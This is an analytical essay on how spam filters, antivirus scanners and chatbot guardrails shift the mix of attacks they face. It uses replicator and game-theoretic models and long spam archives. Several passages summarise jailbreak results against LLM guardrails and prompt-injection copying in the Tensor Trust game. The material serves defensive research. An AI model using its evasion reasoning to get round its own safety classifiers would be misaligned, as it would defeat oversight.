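# How deployed defences change the mix of attacks they face

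## What it means for a defence to select among attacks

Spam filters, virus scanners and the safety classifiers around chatbots stop some attacks and miss others, so the attacks that get through are not a fair sample of those sent. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), the programmer Paul Graham described his own mail filter, which scored each word by how much more often it occurred in spam than in ordinary mail. Spammers had started writing "V1agra" to get past filters that looked for the drug's name, but his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" .9998, so the disguise made the message easier to catch.

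The filter still missed about 0.3% of his spam. Most of that was of one type: a short, neutral line of text and a link, with the sales pitch waiting on a website. Anyone judging by Graham's inbox alone would have thought that spammers had become terse and polite, while the ordinary sort was still piling up in his spam folder. Blocking by itself can produce that skew. The stronger claim is that defences also change what attackers send, and it rests on four premises:

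1. Attackers use many techniques. A technique is a reusable way of attacking, such as a misspelling, a file type or a style of prompt.
2. A defence stops some techniques more often than others.
3. Attackers find out which techniques work.
4. They reuse the ones that worked, and other attackers copy them.

If all four conditions hold, the techniques that a defence misses should make up a growing share of the attack population, meaning all the attacks aimed at a system over a period. A defence's selection pressure is the difference in success it creates between techniques. A technique is evasive relative to a particular defence if that defence detects it less often than the other techniques in use. For example, "V1agra" evades a fixed list of forbidden words but not a filter that retrains on the previous day's spam.

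### How far the premises hold

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. A guardrail is a separate model or filter that screens the chatbot's inputs or outputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one in production, a compact language model that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four guardrails on unsafe prompts, first in plain form and then with jailbreak techniques applied. The best two stopped 81.64% and 76.64% of the plain prompts, and jailbreaking cut their performance by 24.16% and 37.45%.

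Attackers need feedback to learn what works, and defenders sometimes provide it. SpamAssassin, a rule-based filter that anyone could download, listed its reasons for marking a message as spam, which Jeremy Bowers called "pure gold for the potential spammer" in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*. By early 2003, a company called Assurance Systems would run a sender's mail through SpamAssassin and report whether the filter would catch it, as Graham noted in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003). Filters that learn from each user's own mail give spammers much less feedback, because a spammer can't tune a message against his own copy of the filter and has to send out a test mailing for every change. So the third premise depends partly on how the defender has set things up.

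The best direct evidence on reuse comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guarded virtual bank accounts with instructions to a language model and broke into one another's accounts by prompt injection. Prompt injection generally means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, to divert it from its user's task. Players could read every attack made on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *What Victims Take Away* that within a week players had copied 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them and used them against someone else. The figure was 0.72% for attacks that had failed against them, and 0.03% for texts that were circulating among similar players but had never reached them. The 10% rate may not carry over to criminals, because the game rewarded attacking and copying took no effort. The fourth premise relies on the gap between the rates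 for successful and failed attacks.

Criminals copy on a much larger scale through exploit kits, which are packaged sets of attacks on known software flaws. In *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, Allodi and Etalle (2018) report that kits in the preceding years held only three or four exploits each, yet drove millions of attacks, and that the same exploits stayed in use for almost two years before new ones replaced them at scale. They attribute this to kits being updated only when their success rate across all targets falls below what is commercially viable. One well-defended company barely changes that rate. Selection is slow despite the widespread copying because the people who choose the techniques respond to the average target.

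### Six processes that change the mix

Several things can alter the mix of attacks after a defence goes live, and they differ in how much they ask of the attacker.

| Process | What happens | What an attacker has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering effect | The defence blocks some techniques, so the others make up more of what succeeds | Nothing |
| Substitution | Attackers switch from a blocked technique to another | That the old one has stopped working |
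| Deterrence | Attackers give up and the number of attempts falls | That attacking no longer pays |
| Arrival | New attackers turn up with habits of their own | Nothing about the defence |
| Invention | Someone devises a technique that nobody had used | Usually a good deal about the defence |
| Copying | Techniques spread through forums, kits and attack logs | That the technique worked for someone else |

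The filtering effect follows arithmetically from unequal block rates, and a numerical model can give its size. Deterrence can change the mix of attacks as well as their volume. Graham expected filters to ruin the "opt-in" mailers first. These companies claimed that their recipients had subscribed, so they could not forge headers without giving up the pretence. Spammers who were willing to forge headers would remain, and Graham conceded that this "would put the wrong half of the spammers out of business". The average spammer would then be more evasive, even though no individual spammer had changed methods.

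Arrival and copying are easy to confuse because both increase the number of attackers using a known technique. Chen and colleagues could separate them in Tensor Trust, where the reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking.

Attacks also change for reasons unrelated to the defence. Drift is any change over time in the data that a detector meets, whatever the cause, and according to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), it makes models built on old data less accurate. Tom Fawcett's *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* distinguishes two sources of drift. One is that spam topics come and go like fashions. In April 2003 a wave of spam advertised playing cards of Iraq's most wanted men, and soon afterwards few of the words particular to that campaign had any predictive value. The other is that spammers were trying to beat filters by splitting words with stray punctuation and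 invisible HTML comments. The volume of spam drifts too. In 2002 a large number of unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and spam surged worldwide. Carey Nachenberg's talk *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution* (2000) made a similar distinction between viruses that exploited popular new computing platforms and those written in response to better antivirus software. A shift in the mix of attacks after a filter goes live is therefore weak evidence that the filter caused it.

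### Attempted, successful and detected attacks

Attempted attacks are all those that attackers try, successful attacks are those that get through, and detected attacks are those the defender sees. Each group has its own mix of techniques, and a defender usually has a good record of only the detected attacks.

Graham's mail shows how different they can be. Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003 he received about 1,750 spam messages, and four got past his filter. Two happened to use words common in his legitimate mail. One was sent through a badly secured web form on a third party's site, so its headers looked innocent, and it scored .88 against a threshold of .9. The last was neutral text with a link to what was supposedly someone's new homepage. Spammers were then using broken and misspelt words to evade filters, but Graham said he had no trouble catching these, and none of the four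 got through that way.

He could count the misses because he read his own inbox and could recognise spam. Most defenders have no one to do this, and the better a disguise works, the rarer it looks in a log of blocked attacks. In an invented example, attackers send 1,000 attacks, half of them plain and half disguised, and the defence blocks 99% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones. The log then holds 495 plain attacks and 50 disguised ones. A defender who studies it will conclude that about 9% of attacks are disguised, when the true share is half and 450 of the 455 attacks that got through were disguised.

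This problem also affects the usual measures. The block rate is the share of attempted attacks that a defence stops, 54.5% in the example. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that a detector wrongly passes as harmless, here 45.5%, and a defender can't compute it from a log that omits the misses. Many evaluations instead use a static test set, which is a fixed collection of known attacks. If the defender filled one with fresh attacks in the same proportions as the log, the defence would block about 91% of them.

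The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their aim. It can be much lower than the share that gets past the filter. For example, spam that reaches an inbox but draws no reply earns its sender nothing, and Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), put the response rate at 15 per million at best. For jailbreaks, researchers often report an attack's success rate only in its strongest configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other templates and settings of the same attack succeeded on prompts where the strongest one had failed, so a defender who patches only the reported version remains vulnerable to the others.

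Tensor Trust is a rare case where all the attempts are on record. The database holds 415,644 attacks on other players, of which 7.9% succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the model replied with exactly "access granted".

### Where the idea came from

Antivirus researchers described the pattern before the writers of spam filters did. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, attributed viruses' growing sophistication partly to antivirus producers. Early scanners searched files for a signature, a string of bytes found in every copy of a virus. Virus writers began to encrypt the body of the virus, usually with a different key for each infection. Only a short decryption routine stayed constant, so scanners searched for that. Virus writers then developed polymorphic viruses, which build a new decryption routine each time they spread. Antivirus companies responded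 by running suspect programs inside a simulated computer and waiting for the virus to decrypt itself.

In 2002, Graham compared most earlier antispam techniques to pesticides that only "create a new, resistant strain of bugs". He had more hope for his own filter because it would learn spammers' new tricks as they appeared. But he accepted that anyone proposing a filter has to say how well spammers could get past it if they knew exactly how it worked. His answer was that they would have to make their messages indistinguishable from each user's ordinary mail. Security researchers now call this kind of attempt an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test.

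Bowers replied that spammers would build statistical filters of their own, write messages that passed them, and leave everyone with spam that even people struggled to spot. He predicted that the filters would stop working less than a year after wide deployment. In *OT: spam filtering idea*, a post to a Python mailing list, Wright (2003) quoted an objection from the programmer Tim Peters. Peters argued that spam is full of capitals and huge fonts because they raise the response rate, so a spammer who drops them to satisfy the filter loses customers. The message that best evades the filter may therefore not be the one worth sending.

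In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) applied the biological requirements for evolution to malware: replication, variation and differential fitness (some variants reproduce more than others). They sketched malware that would pick up working pieces of code from its surroundings at random, while security software removed the copies it recognised. Nobody had built such malware, and as far as they knew, existing malware was engineered by people. Its successive versions changed in appearance but not in function. They concluded that differential fitness was absent, since a detector that recognised the behaviour would catch every disguised copy at once. That conclusion seems too strong, because appearance decides which copies survive against a scanner that matches bytes.

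### Where the analogy with evolution fails

Biological mutations are random and mostly harmful, but viruses can survive them because there are so many viruses. Nachenberg pointed out that a computer virus that changed its own code at random would most likely crash the infected program and reveal itself, so virus writers used purpose-built "mutation engines" that produced only working code. A few changes did happen by accident, but they were minor compared with the deliberate work. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a corrupted copy of the W95/CIH virus that most scanners then missed, and a fault in Microsoft Word that scrambled macro viruses into thousands of variants.

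Attackers also plan. A spammer with a copy of the filter can discard a hundred drafts before sending one message, so the defender never sees the failures that would be visible in natural selection. Attackers deliberately copy techniques from strangers, whereas a mutation spreads mainly through its carrier's descendants. A technique can remain in a kit or on a forum after its inventor has stopped attacking. Selection among attacks can therefore be far faster than biological selection, or almost stop if the kit's seller sees no reason to update it. Attackers can also decide that attacking isn't worth the trouble and do something else. Germs can't make that choice, so a model borrowed from antibiotic resistance has no natural place for deterrence.

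### Three predictions about attackers

In 2002, Bowers predicted that defences would drive escalation, while Graham thought that good filtering would mostly reduce attacks. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), he reported being sent about 45 spam messages a day, of which roughly one a week reached his inbox, and predicted that spammers would give up if everyone's filter worked as well. Research on ordinary crime gives his view some support. When a place becomes harder to rob, offenders move elsewhere in only a minority of cases, and nearby places become safer about as often.

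The remaining possibility is that most attackers hardly change. Bowers moved towards this view about four years later, in *The War On Spam - I Was Wrong*. The filters still worked, and he had never seen the attack he would have written to defeat them. He suspected that anyone clever enough to write it could find legal work that paid better. The slow turnover of exploit kits also fits this view.

Researchers could use records of attempted attacks to distinguish these views. If attackers escalate, evasive techniques should make up a rising share of attempts after a defence goes live, and the defence's block rate should fall. If defences mainly deter attackers, the number of attempts should drop, whether or not the mix changes. If most attackers carry on as before, attempts should look much the same from year to year, and only the mix of successful attacks should change, because of the filtering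 effect.

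## Models of how blocking changes the mix of attacks

An invented example shows how large the filtering effect can be. Attackers make 1,000 attempts on an undefended system, and every attempt succeeds. They use technique A in 800 of them, technique B in 150 and technique C in 50. The defender then installs a filter that stops 95% of A, 40% of B and 10% of C. If the attackers change nothing, 175 attempts succeed: 40 with A, 90 with B and 45 with C.

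C's share of successful attacks has risen from 5% to 26%, even though the number of successful C attacks has fallen from 50 to 45. A security team that recorded only successful attacks might think that attackers had switched to C to get past the filter, although the attempts haven't changed.

### When attackers copy what works

A common way to model imitation is the replicator rule, which biologists use for competing types in a population:

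new share = old share × (the technique's success rate ÷ the average success rate)

In the first round, C makes up 5% of attempts and succeeds 90% of the time, while the average success rate is 17.5%. C's new share is therefore 5% × 90 ÷ 17.5, or about 26%. This equals its share of the first round's successes, because the rule is equivalent to each attacker copying a random successful attack from the previous round. The table continues the example over five rounds of 1,000 attempts, with the filter unchanged and the figures rounded.

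| Round | A attempts | B attempts | C attempts | Successes | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 150 | 50 | 175 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 229 | 514 | 257 | 551 | 44.9% |
| 3 | 21 | 560 | 420 | 715 | 28.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 470 | 529 | 758 | 24.2% |
| 5 | 0 | 372 | 628 | 788 | 21.2% |

The block rate falls by almost half in one round although the filter hasn't changed, and the number of successful attacks more than triples. A filter can still be worth having after losing most of its block rate. Here, successful attacks remain well below the 1,000 of the undefended system and can never exceed 900, because the filter still blocks a tenth of C.

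B's share grows the most at first, peaks at 56% of attempts in round three and then falls. A technique's share grows only while its success rate is above average, and the average rises as A disappears. B's 60% success rate is far above average in round one but below average by round three, when 71% of attempts succeed. A defender who extrapolated from the first two rounds would prepare for the wrong technique.

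The rule can't introduce a new technique, because a technique that nobody uses has a share of zero, and zero multiplied by any success rate is still zero. New techniques have to be added from outside the model.

### The price of evasion

So far C has cost no more than A, which leaves it unclear why so few attackers used it to begin with. Suppose that a success is worth 1 to the attacker and that each C attempt costs an extra amount c, for the work of disguising it. Before the filter, A pays 1 and C pays 1 − c, so even a small cost keeps C rare. With the filter in place, A pays 0.05 on average and C pays 0.90 − c. C outgrows A only if

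0.90 − c > 0.05, which means c < 0.85.

If A were the only alternative, an attacker would therefore give up as much as 85% of the value of a success to escape this filter. But B is also available, and if it has no extra cost, its payoff is 0.60 and C outgrows it only if c is below 0.30. If c were 0.50, C would grow faster than A but slower than B, so attackers would end up using B and the block rate would settle near 40% instead of 10%. The availability of a low-cost, moderately evasive technique can thus keep attackers from adopting one that is worse for the defender.

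Evading a filter may also weaken the attack. Tim Peters argued that spam without capitals and huge fonts draws fewer customers. But if a C message that arrived earned only a tenth as much as an A message, C would still earn 0.09 per attempt, compared with A's 0.05. His argument holds for a filter that stops half of the plain spam, but not for one that stops 95% of it. A disguise that takes a week to write is a lot of work for one spammer, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of each attempt for spammers who buy a kit that includes it.

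### What slows or stops the shift

If attackers can't tell which attempts succeeded, they have nothing to copy, and every later round matches the first row of the table. If they can tell, but only one in ten copies a success each round and the rest don't change, C rises from 5% to about 7% of attempts in the second round. The block rate then falls from 82.5% to 78.7%, a change that ordinary fluctuation could hide.

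A filter also exerts no selection pressure if it blocks every technique at the same rate, whether that rate is zero or 82.5%. A filter that stops 82.5% of A, of B and of C lets through 175 attacks in round one, as the original filter does, and 175 in every later round. Iliopoulos and colleagues relied on this point in their argument about detectors of malicious behaviour.

It is harder to recognise when attackers have left. Suppose nobody copies, and everyone whose attempt fails gives up and is not replaced. The second round then has 175 attempts: 40 with A, 90 with B and 45 with C. The proportions and the 45% block rate are the same as under copying, but only about 97 attacks succeed, compared with 551 under copying. To distinguish a defence that has driven most attackers away from one that they have all learned to evade, the defender needs to know the number of attempts as well as the shares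 and block rate.

Attackers can also respond by making more attempts of the same kind. An A attempt succeeds one time in twenty, so the users of A can restore their 800 successes by making 16,000 attempts. This raises the block rate to 94%, but it also raises total successes from 175 to 935. Such a response is realistic where attempts are nearly free, as with spam.

### An attacker who works out the best disguise

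Unlike the replicator rule, which describes a crowd of imitators, game models describe an attacker who calculates. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues built an early one for spam in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They decided against evolutionary game theory, partly because it assumes an infinite population whose members have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. They also gave up on finding a general Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own, because there were far too many possible strategies and because the idea assumes that opponents play optimally, which they thought "highly unrealistic" here.

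In their model, the players take turns instead. The filter starts as naive Bayes, which scores words much as Graham's filter did and flags a message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer knows every score. For each message the filter would flag, he looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. He makes the changes if they cost less than he gains by getting through, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. This applies the earlier condition on c to each message separately.

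The new filter works backwards from each message it receives. It identifies the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their probabilities. It includes the probability that the message is undisguised spam only if the spammer would have had no reason to disguise it, or no way to do so that was worth the effort.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. When blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than admitting a spam, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages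 and the redesigned filter missed 164.

The recovery from 481 misses to 93 depends on the filter having exact information about the spammer's costs, gains and method. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that the new filter also blocked less legitimate mail. It treated a message that looked like plain spam as probably innocent, because a real spammer would have disguised it. By the same formula, the filter would pass plain spam from anyone who hadn't disguised it. In the word-adding test the spammer was able to disguise every message, so the 387 that the ordinary filter caught would all have got through the new filter if he had left them unchanged. A filter that assumes every attacker has moved to technique C would therefore miss attackers still using technique A.

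Dalvi and colleagues also let the word-adding game run for further rounds, with the spammer training his own copy of the filter on the filter's latest decisions. The spammer padded his messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Those words became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. When he dropped them, the filter began to trust them again, and he went back to using them. The two sides never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. A technique may therefore disappear from attacks only because the current filter is good at catching it.

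### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, responds after seeing it. A good leader chooses with the response in mind, which can change which filter is best. The defender in the example might also have a second filter, which stops 60% of every technique. Against the original attempts, it lets through 400 attacks, while the first filter lets through 175. But the second filter creates no selection pressure, so under the replicator rule it lets through 400 in every round. After two rounds the first filter has still let through fewer attacks in total, 726 compared with 800. After three it has let through more, 1,441 compared with 1,200, and the gap keeps growing. The right choice depends on how fast attackers copy and how soon the defender will replace the filter, and a test on last year's attacks doesn't measure either.

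Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, cast the spam filter as the leader and the sender of spam as the follower. *Strategic Classification* (2015) stated the game in general form. A Jury publishes a classifier, and a Contestant who has read it alters the items to be classified, at a cost that both sides know. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which candidates with a true score of 50 or more deserve to pass. A cut-off of 50 would sort them perfectly if nobody cheated. If candidates can raise their scores a little, the Jury can anticipate this and still sort them perfectly by setting the cut-off at 52.

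That solution works because the deserving candidates cheat as well. Someone with a true score of 51 passes only by pushing it up to 52. People who write ordinary email don't adjust it to get past a filter, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed that legitimate messages never change. A defender who tightens a threshold to allow for evasion will therefore usually block some legitimate traffic, a problem that the exam example leaves out.

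The attacker can also be the leader. In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) studied a detector that catches as many attacks as it can while keeping false alarms under a fixed limit, but doesn't account for tampering with its input. An attacker sits between the user and the detector and rewrites the messages. He wants to lower the detection rate, but incurs a penalty, scaled by a number λ, for moving the messages away from their original distribution. His best policy is to multiply the probability of every message that the detector would flag by e^(−1/λ), then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

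If the detector catches 82.5% of attacks when nobody tampers, this formula gives a detection rate of 63% at λ = 1, 39% at λ = 0.5 and 8% at λ = 0.25. Detection falls to zero as the penalty vanishes, and the attacker stops tampering as the penalty grows without limit. Like the replicator rule, the formula multiplies each old share by a factor that depends on success and then rescales. A single attacker who finds it hard to depart from old habits can therefore produce the same kind of gradual shift as a crowd of imitators.

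Hu and colleagues then had the detector allow for tampering by treating each message as one an attacker might have chosen. This recovered only part of the performance lost to the attacker, whereas in the word-adding test it recovered nearly all of it. One likely reason is that this attacker also plans for a detector that allows for tampering, while the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues believed he faced an ordinary filter.

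### How much the players need to know

All these games assume that the players know a great deal. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and asked how an attacker could learn enough to evade it. They found efficient ways to reverse engineer linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, and demonstrated them on spam data. Perfect knowledge is therefore a reasonable approximation when attackers can freely probe a simple filter, but a poor one when they can observe few of a filter's decisions.

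The assumption that the defender knows the attacker's costs is harder to justify. Part of the cost of disguising spam is lost customers, and even the spammer may not know how large that loss is. *Strategic Classification* also assumes that costs have a special "separable" form, which in effect reduces the many ways of altering an item to a few dimensions. Its result that the best classifier is a simple threshold depends on this assumption, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) describes as strong and somewhat unrealistic.

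*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the leader's problem is hard even when the Jury knows the population, the costs and the correct answers. Finding even a locally optimal classifier is "PLS-hard", which puts it among the hardest problems of local search, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. A defender can compare two or three candidate filters, as in the example above, but can't expect to compute the best possible one.

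### Retraining on the attacks that a filter provokes

In practice, most defenders collect recent attacks, retrain and repeat rather than solve a game. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked whether this process settles on one filter. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the thing predicted. Their framework models the distribution of data that each filter produces once deployed, but not the attacker's reasoning. A filter is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same filter.

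Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a unique stable filter from any starting point:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the filter's settings. β measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the filter's training objective. γ measures how sharply that objective curves, and hence how quickly it worsens as the settings move away from the best ones. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable filter by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining converges to that filter if εβ/γ is below one.

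Suppose, for example, that a filter would give some cue a weight of 10 if it were trained on spam whose senders ignored the filter. Spammers use the cue less when it counts against them, so each retraining sets the weight to 10 minus half the current weight. Starting at 10, the weight goes to 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.875, and approaches 6.67. If each retraining subtracts the full current weight instead, the weight alternates between 10 and 0 and never settles, because the defender keeps fitting the filter to spammers who have already changed how much they use the cue.

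Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail to converge if the objective isn't sharply curved, if it isn't smooth, or if ε reaches γ/β. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that convergence is no longer guaranteed when any one of the three assumptions fails, though retraining may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Taking one small step at each update instead of refitting fully also led to convergence for weak responses, although none of the settings met that procedure's theoretical condition.

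The same work proves that under suitable assumptions a stable filter is close to the best possible one, and that the distance between them shrinks as ε shrinks. If attackers respond strongly, the two can be far apart. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there never contradict the model. Data gathered under one filter can't show which attacks a different filter would have drawn. The paper also distinguishes learning, or fitting the current data well, from steering, or choosing a model that moves the data somewhere more convenient. The even filter fits the original attacks less well but performs better by steering.

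The basic framework also has no memory. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, no matter when it is deployed. This does not hold in the A, B and C example, where the same filter faces 80% A in the first round and 2% in the third. Later work has extended the theory to populations that respond gradually, which seems a better starting point for modelling attackers because techniques take time to spread.

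### Whether attackers respond smoothly

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the filter produces a small change in the attacks, but perfectly rational attackers wouldn't behave that way. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, showed that people who know the decision rule and maximise their gains either move exactly to the threshold or don't move at all. Their scores should cluster at the threshold, with a gap just below it.

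Real data rarely look like that. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which ran smoothly across the 620 mark that lenders commonly used as a cut-off for prime loans. Scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted grades, and the jumps disappeared after a marking reform. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid participants if it guessed that they were high earners. Those who saw the exact formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. None of these people was a professional attacker, and a spammer who can test drafts against a copy of the filter probably comes closer to perfectly rational behaviour.

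The assumption matters because retraining can behave very differently when some people don't respond. In a simple model with one score and one threshold, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that a stable threshold exists if everyone is perfectly strategic or if nobody is, but not if some people are and the rest never react. In the mixed case, only the people who don't react remain in the range below the threshold, so retraining lowers the threshold to classify them better. The strategic people can then pass with less effort, so the next retraining raises the threshold again, and it swings between two values indefinitely.

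*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that retraining converges under a weaker condition when some of the data never reacts. If half of the data is inert, the other half can be twice as sensitive and retraining will still converge. Although this seems to contradict Jagadeesan and colleagues, the two results rest on different assumptions. The 2026 paper keeps the smooth objective and bounded sensitivity of Perdomo and colleagues, so the inert data only dilute the response. Jagadeesan and colleagues count errors and let strategic people jump, so the inert group opens a gap that the retrained classifier exploits. When they gave each person a slightly wrong idea of the threshold, the jumps smoothed out and stable points existed again, even with non-reacting people mixed in.

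The smooth models are therefore more plausible for a defence that faces many independent attackers who each know the filter only roughly, and a large group of attackers who never change should make retraining easier. These conclusions can fail when many attackers rely on a few suppliers. When the makers of an exploit kit replace its contents, millions of attacks change together, and the defender sees a jump even though most of the kit's users did not choose to change anything.

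## Long archives of spam, malware and phishing

Spam is the easiest way to test whether attackers abandon the techniques that filters catch and copy the ones that filters miss, because people have kept millions of dated messages. Some collections come from spam traps, addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence. Everything that arrives at a trap is spam, and an unfiltered trap records what spammers attempt, not just what gets through.

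Calton Pu and Steve Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) classifies spam techniques by whether they died out or stayed in use. Pu and Webb ran SpamAssassin on about three years of spam and recorded which of its rules each message matched. Each rule looks for one mark of spam, such as a misspelt "Viagra" or an impossible date, and SpamAssassin flags a message if the total score of its matching rules passes a threshold. Pu and Webb treated each rule as the sign of a technique and tracked the share of spam that matched it. They called the pattern extinction if the share fell to zero or nearly so, and co-existence if the technique was still in steady use at the end of the period even though the filter could detect it. They classed curves that mixed the two patterns or varied erratically as "complex".

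Of their 495 rules, 48% showed extinction, 13% co-existence and 39% a complex pattern. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007 and found 51% extinction, 31% co-existence and 18% complex patterns.

Both studies thus found that about half of the techniques died out, but they may have used different definitions of extinction. Pu and Webb hadn't published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Under theirs, a technique with no matches in the final month can't count as co-existing, and it counts as extinct unless its share had swung widely. Irwin and Friedman's collection averaged 3,385 messages a month, compared with 38,889 in the original study. A technique used in one spam in 10,000 would be missing from a month of 3,385 messages about 71% of the time by chance, so some of the techniques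 counted as extinct were probably just rare.

A rule can also stop matching spam while spammers still use the technique it targets. Irwin and Friedman suggested that all the rules tend towards extinction, because spam evolves beyond the form each rule was written to match. If spammers start using a new misspelling of "Viagra", the old rule stops matching, even though they are still misspelling drug names for the same reason.

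The two collections also sample different populations. Pu and Webb used SpamArchive, a public collection to which people sent spam they had received. Webb, Caverlee and Pu (2006), in *Introducing the Webb Spam Corpus*, put its size at more than 1.4 million messages between November 2002 and January 2006. Irwin and Friedman combined two sources. One was a personal mail server whose owner had picked out the spam by hand and with filters, so it over-represents detected attacks. The other was a mail system for about 3,000 school users, where another server had already applied blacklists and checks on the sender's behaviour, so the spam collected there had already got past one defence. Neither source is an unbiased record of attempted attacks, and Irwin and Friedman called the comparison with the earlier study severely limited.

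SpamAssassin's developers drop rules that they no longer find useful, and only 383 of the 795 rules in the version 3.1 series remained in 3.2. Anyone who studies old spam with a single release will therefore overlook techniques whose rules were dropped before that release.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues dealt with this by using filters from several years. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, dating from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2,223,353 messages that spam traps had collected between 1998 and 2010. They used only the rules that examine the message itself, because old copies of the outside blacklists were not always available. The rules changed a great deal between releases. For example, release 3.2.0, from January 2007, added 367 and dropped 231.

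They believed that Pu and Webb had used the same archive they did, Bruce Guenter's Spam Archive, which he collected from traps he ran. Pu and Webb seem to have used a different archive with a nearly identical name. The mistake is harmless, and having two archives is slightly helpful, since a pattern that turns up in both studies doesn't depend on one person's traps.

Their first measure was the average number of rules from each release that a message matched, counting only the rules new to that release. This number peaked in the year each release came out, then fell for all but the last release, which had been out for less than a year when the data ended. The rules from 2002 lost matches more slowly than the others, which suggests that some old tactics lasted a long time.

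The second measure was which release matched the most rules in each message, this time counting its whole ruleset. Release 3.2.0 was the best filter for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007, the year it came out. Every release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compete with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Calais Guerra and colleagues took this as a clear sign that developers build a release from the spam they have seen, and that spammers start to abandon the tactics it targets once it is out.

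The drop from 65% to 30% is easy to misread, because this measure ranks releases against each other. A release can lose first place on a message without matching fewer rules, if another release matches more. Release 3.3.0 did better than 3.2.0 on much of the spam from before its own release in 2009, with 2006 the exception. Its developers could study the spam of 2007 and 2008 before choosing their rules. The falling curves from the first measure don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the marks of spam were changing.

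### Old spam beside new

Old and new kinds of spam circulated together throughout the twelve years. In 2010, the latest filter release worked best on about 60% of messages, and an older release worked better on the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggested that some spammers still used old bulk-mail software or still believed in old methods.

They also grouped the messages by which releases would have flagged them. Four groups emerged:

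| Share of all messages | Which releases flagged them | When they were common |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | All six, at rates from 57% for the oldest to 98% for 3.2.0 | Dominant until about 2004, still about 20% in 2010 |
| 36% | The two newest caught nearly all, the three oldest at most 7% | Dominant from about 2004, still almost 50% in 2010 |
| 12% | The newest caught nearly all, the others at most 20% | Under 10% until 2007, then growing |
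| 11% | None caught more than a third | Mostly before 2002 |

The second group at first behaves much like technique C in the replicator model. It became the most common kind of spam when the filters of the time caught little of it by content, and it remained so until release 3.2.0 could detect it. Three years later it was still nearly half of all spam, although it should have shrunk if spammers were quick to drop what filters catch. Calais Guerra and colleagues called it the "new classical" kind.

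In the third group, release 3.2.0 caught almost none of the messages, although the release from 2002 had caught 18%, so a newer ruleset can catch less than an older one. Spam that 3.2.0 would have caught better than its successor also rose slightly in 2010, and Calais Guerra and colleagues wondered whether spammers had returned to a tactic once the rules against it had weakened. Dalvi and colleagues had seen that cycle in their simulated game, but a small rise at the end of a series is weak evidence that it happens in real mail.

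These figures don't measure the share of spam that reached people's inboxes. In normal use, SpamAssassin also relied on blacklists and other outside evidence, so it would have stopped some messages that the content rules missed.

### Techniques that vanished and techniques that spread

Most techniques became less common after a release began detecting them, but some became several times more common. The table gives examples from both ends of the range that Calais Guerra and colleagues found, with descriptions based on the rule names.

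| Mark of spam | Year the rule came out | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid message ID in the style of Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
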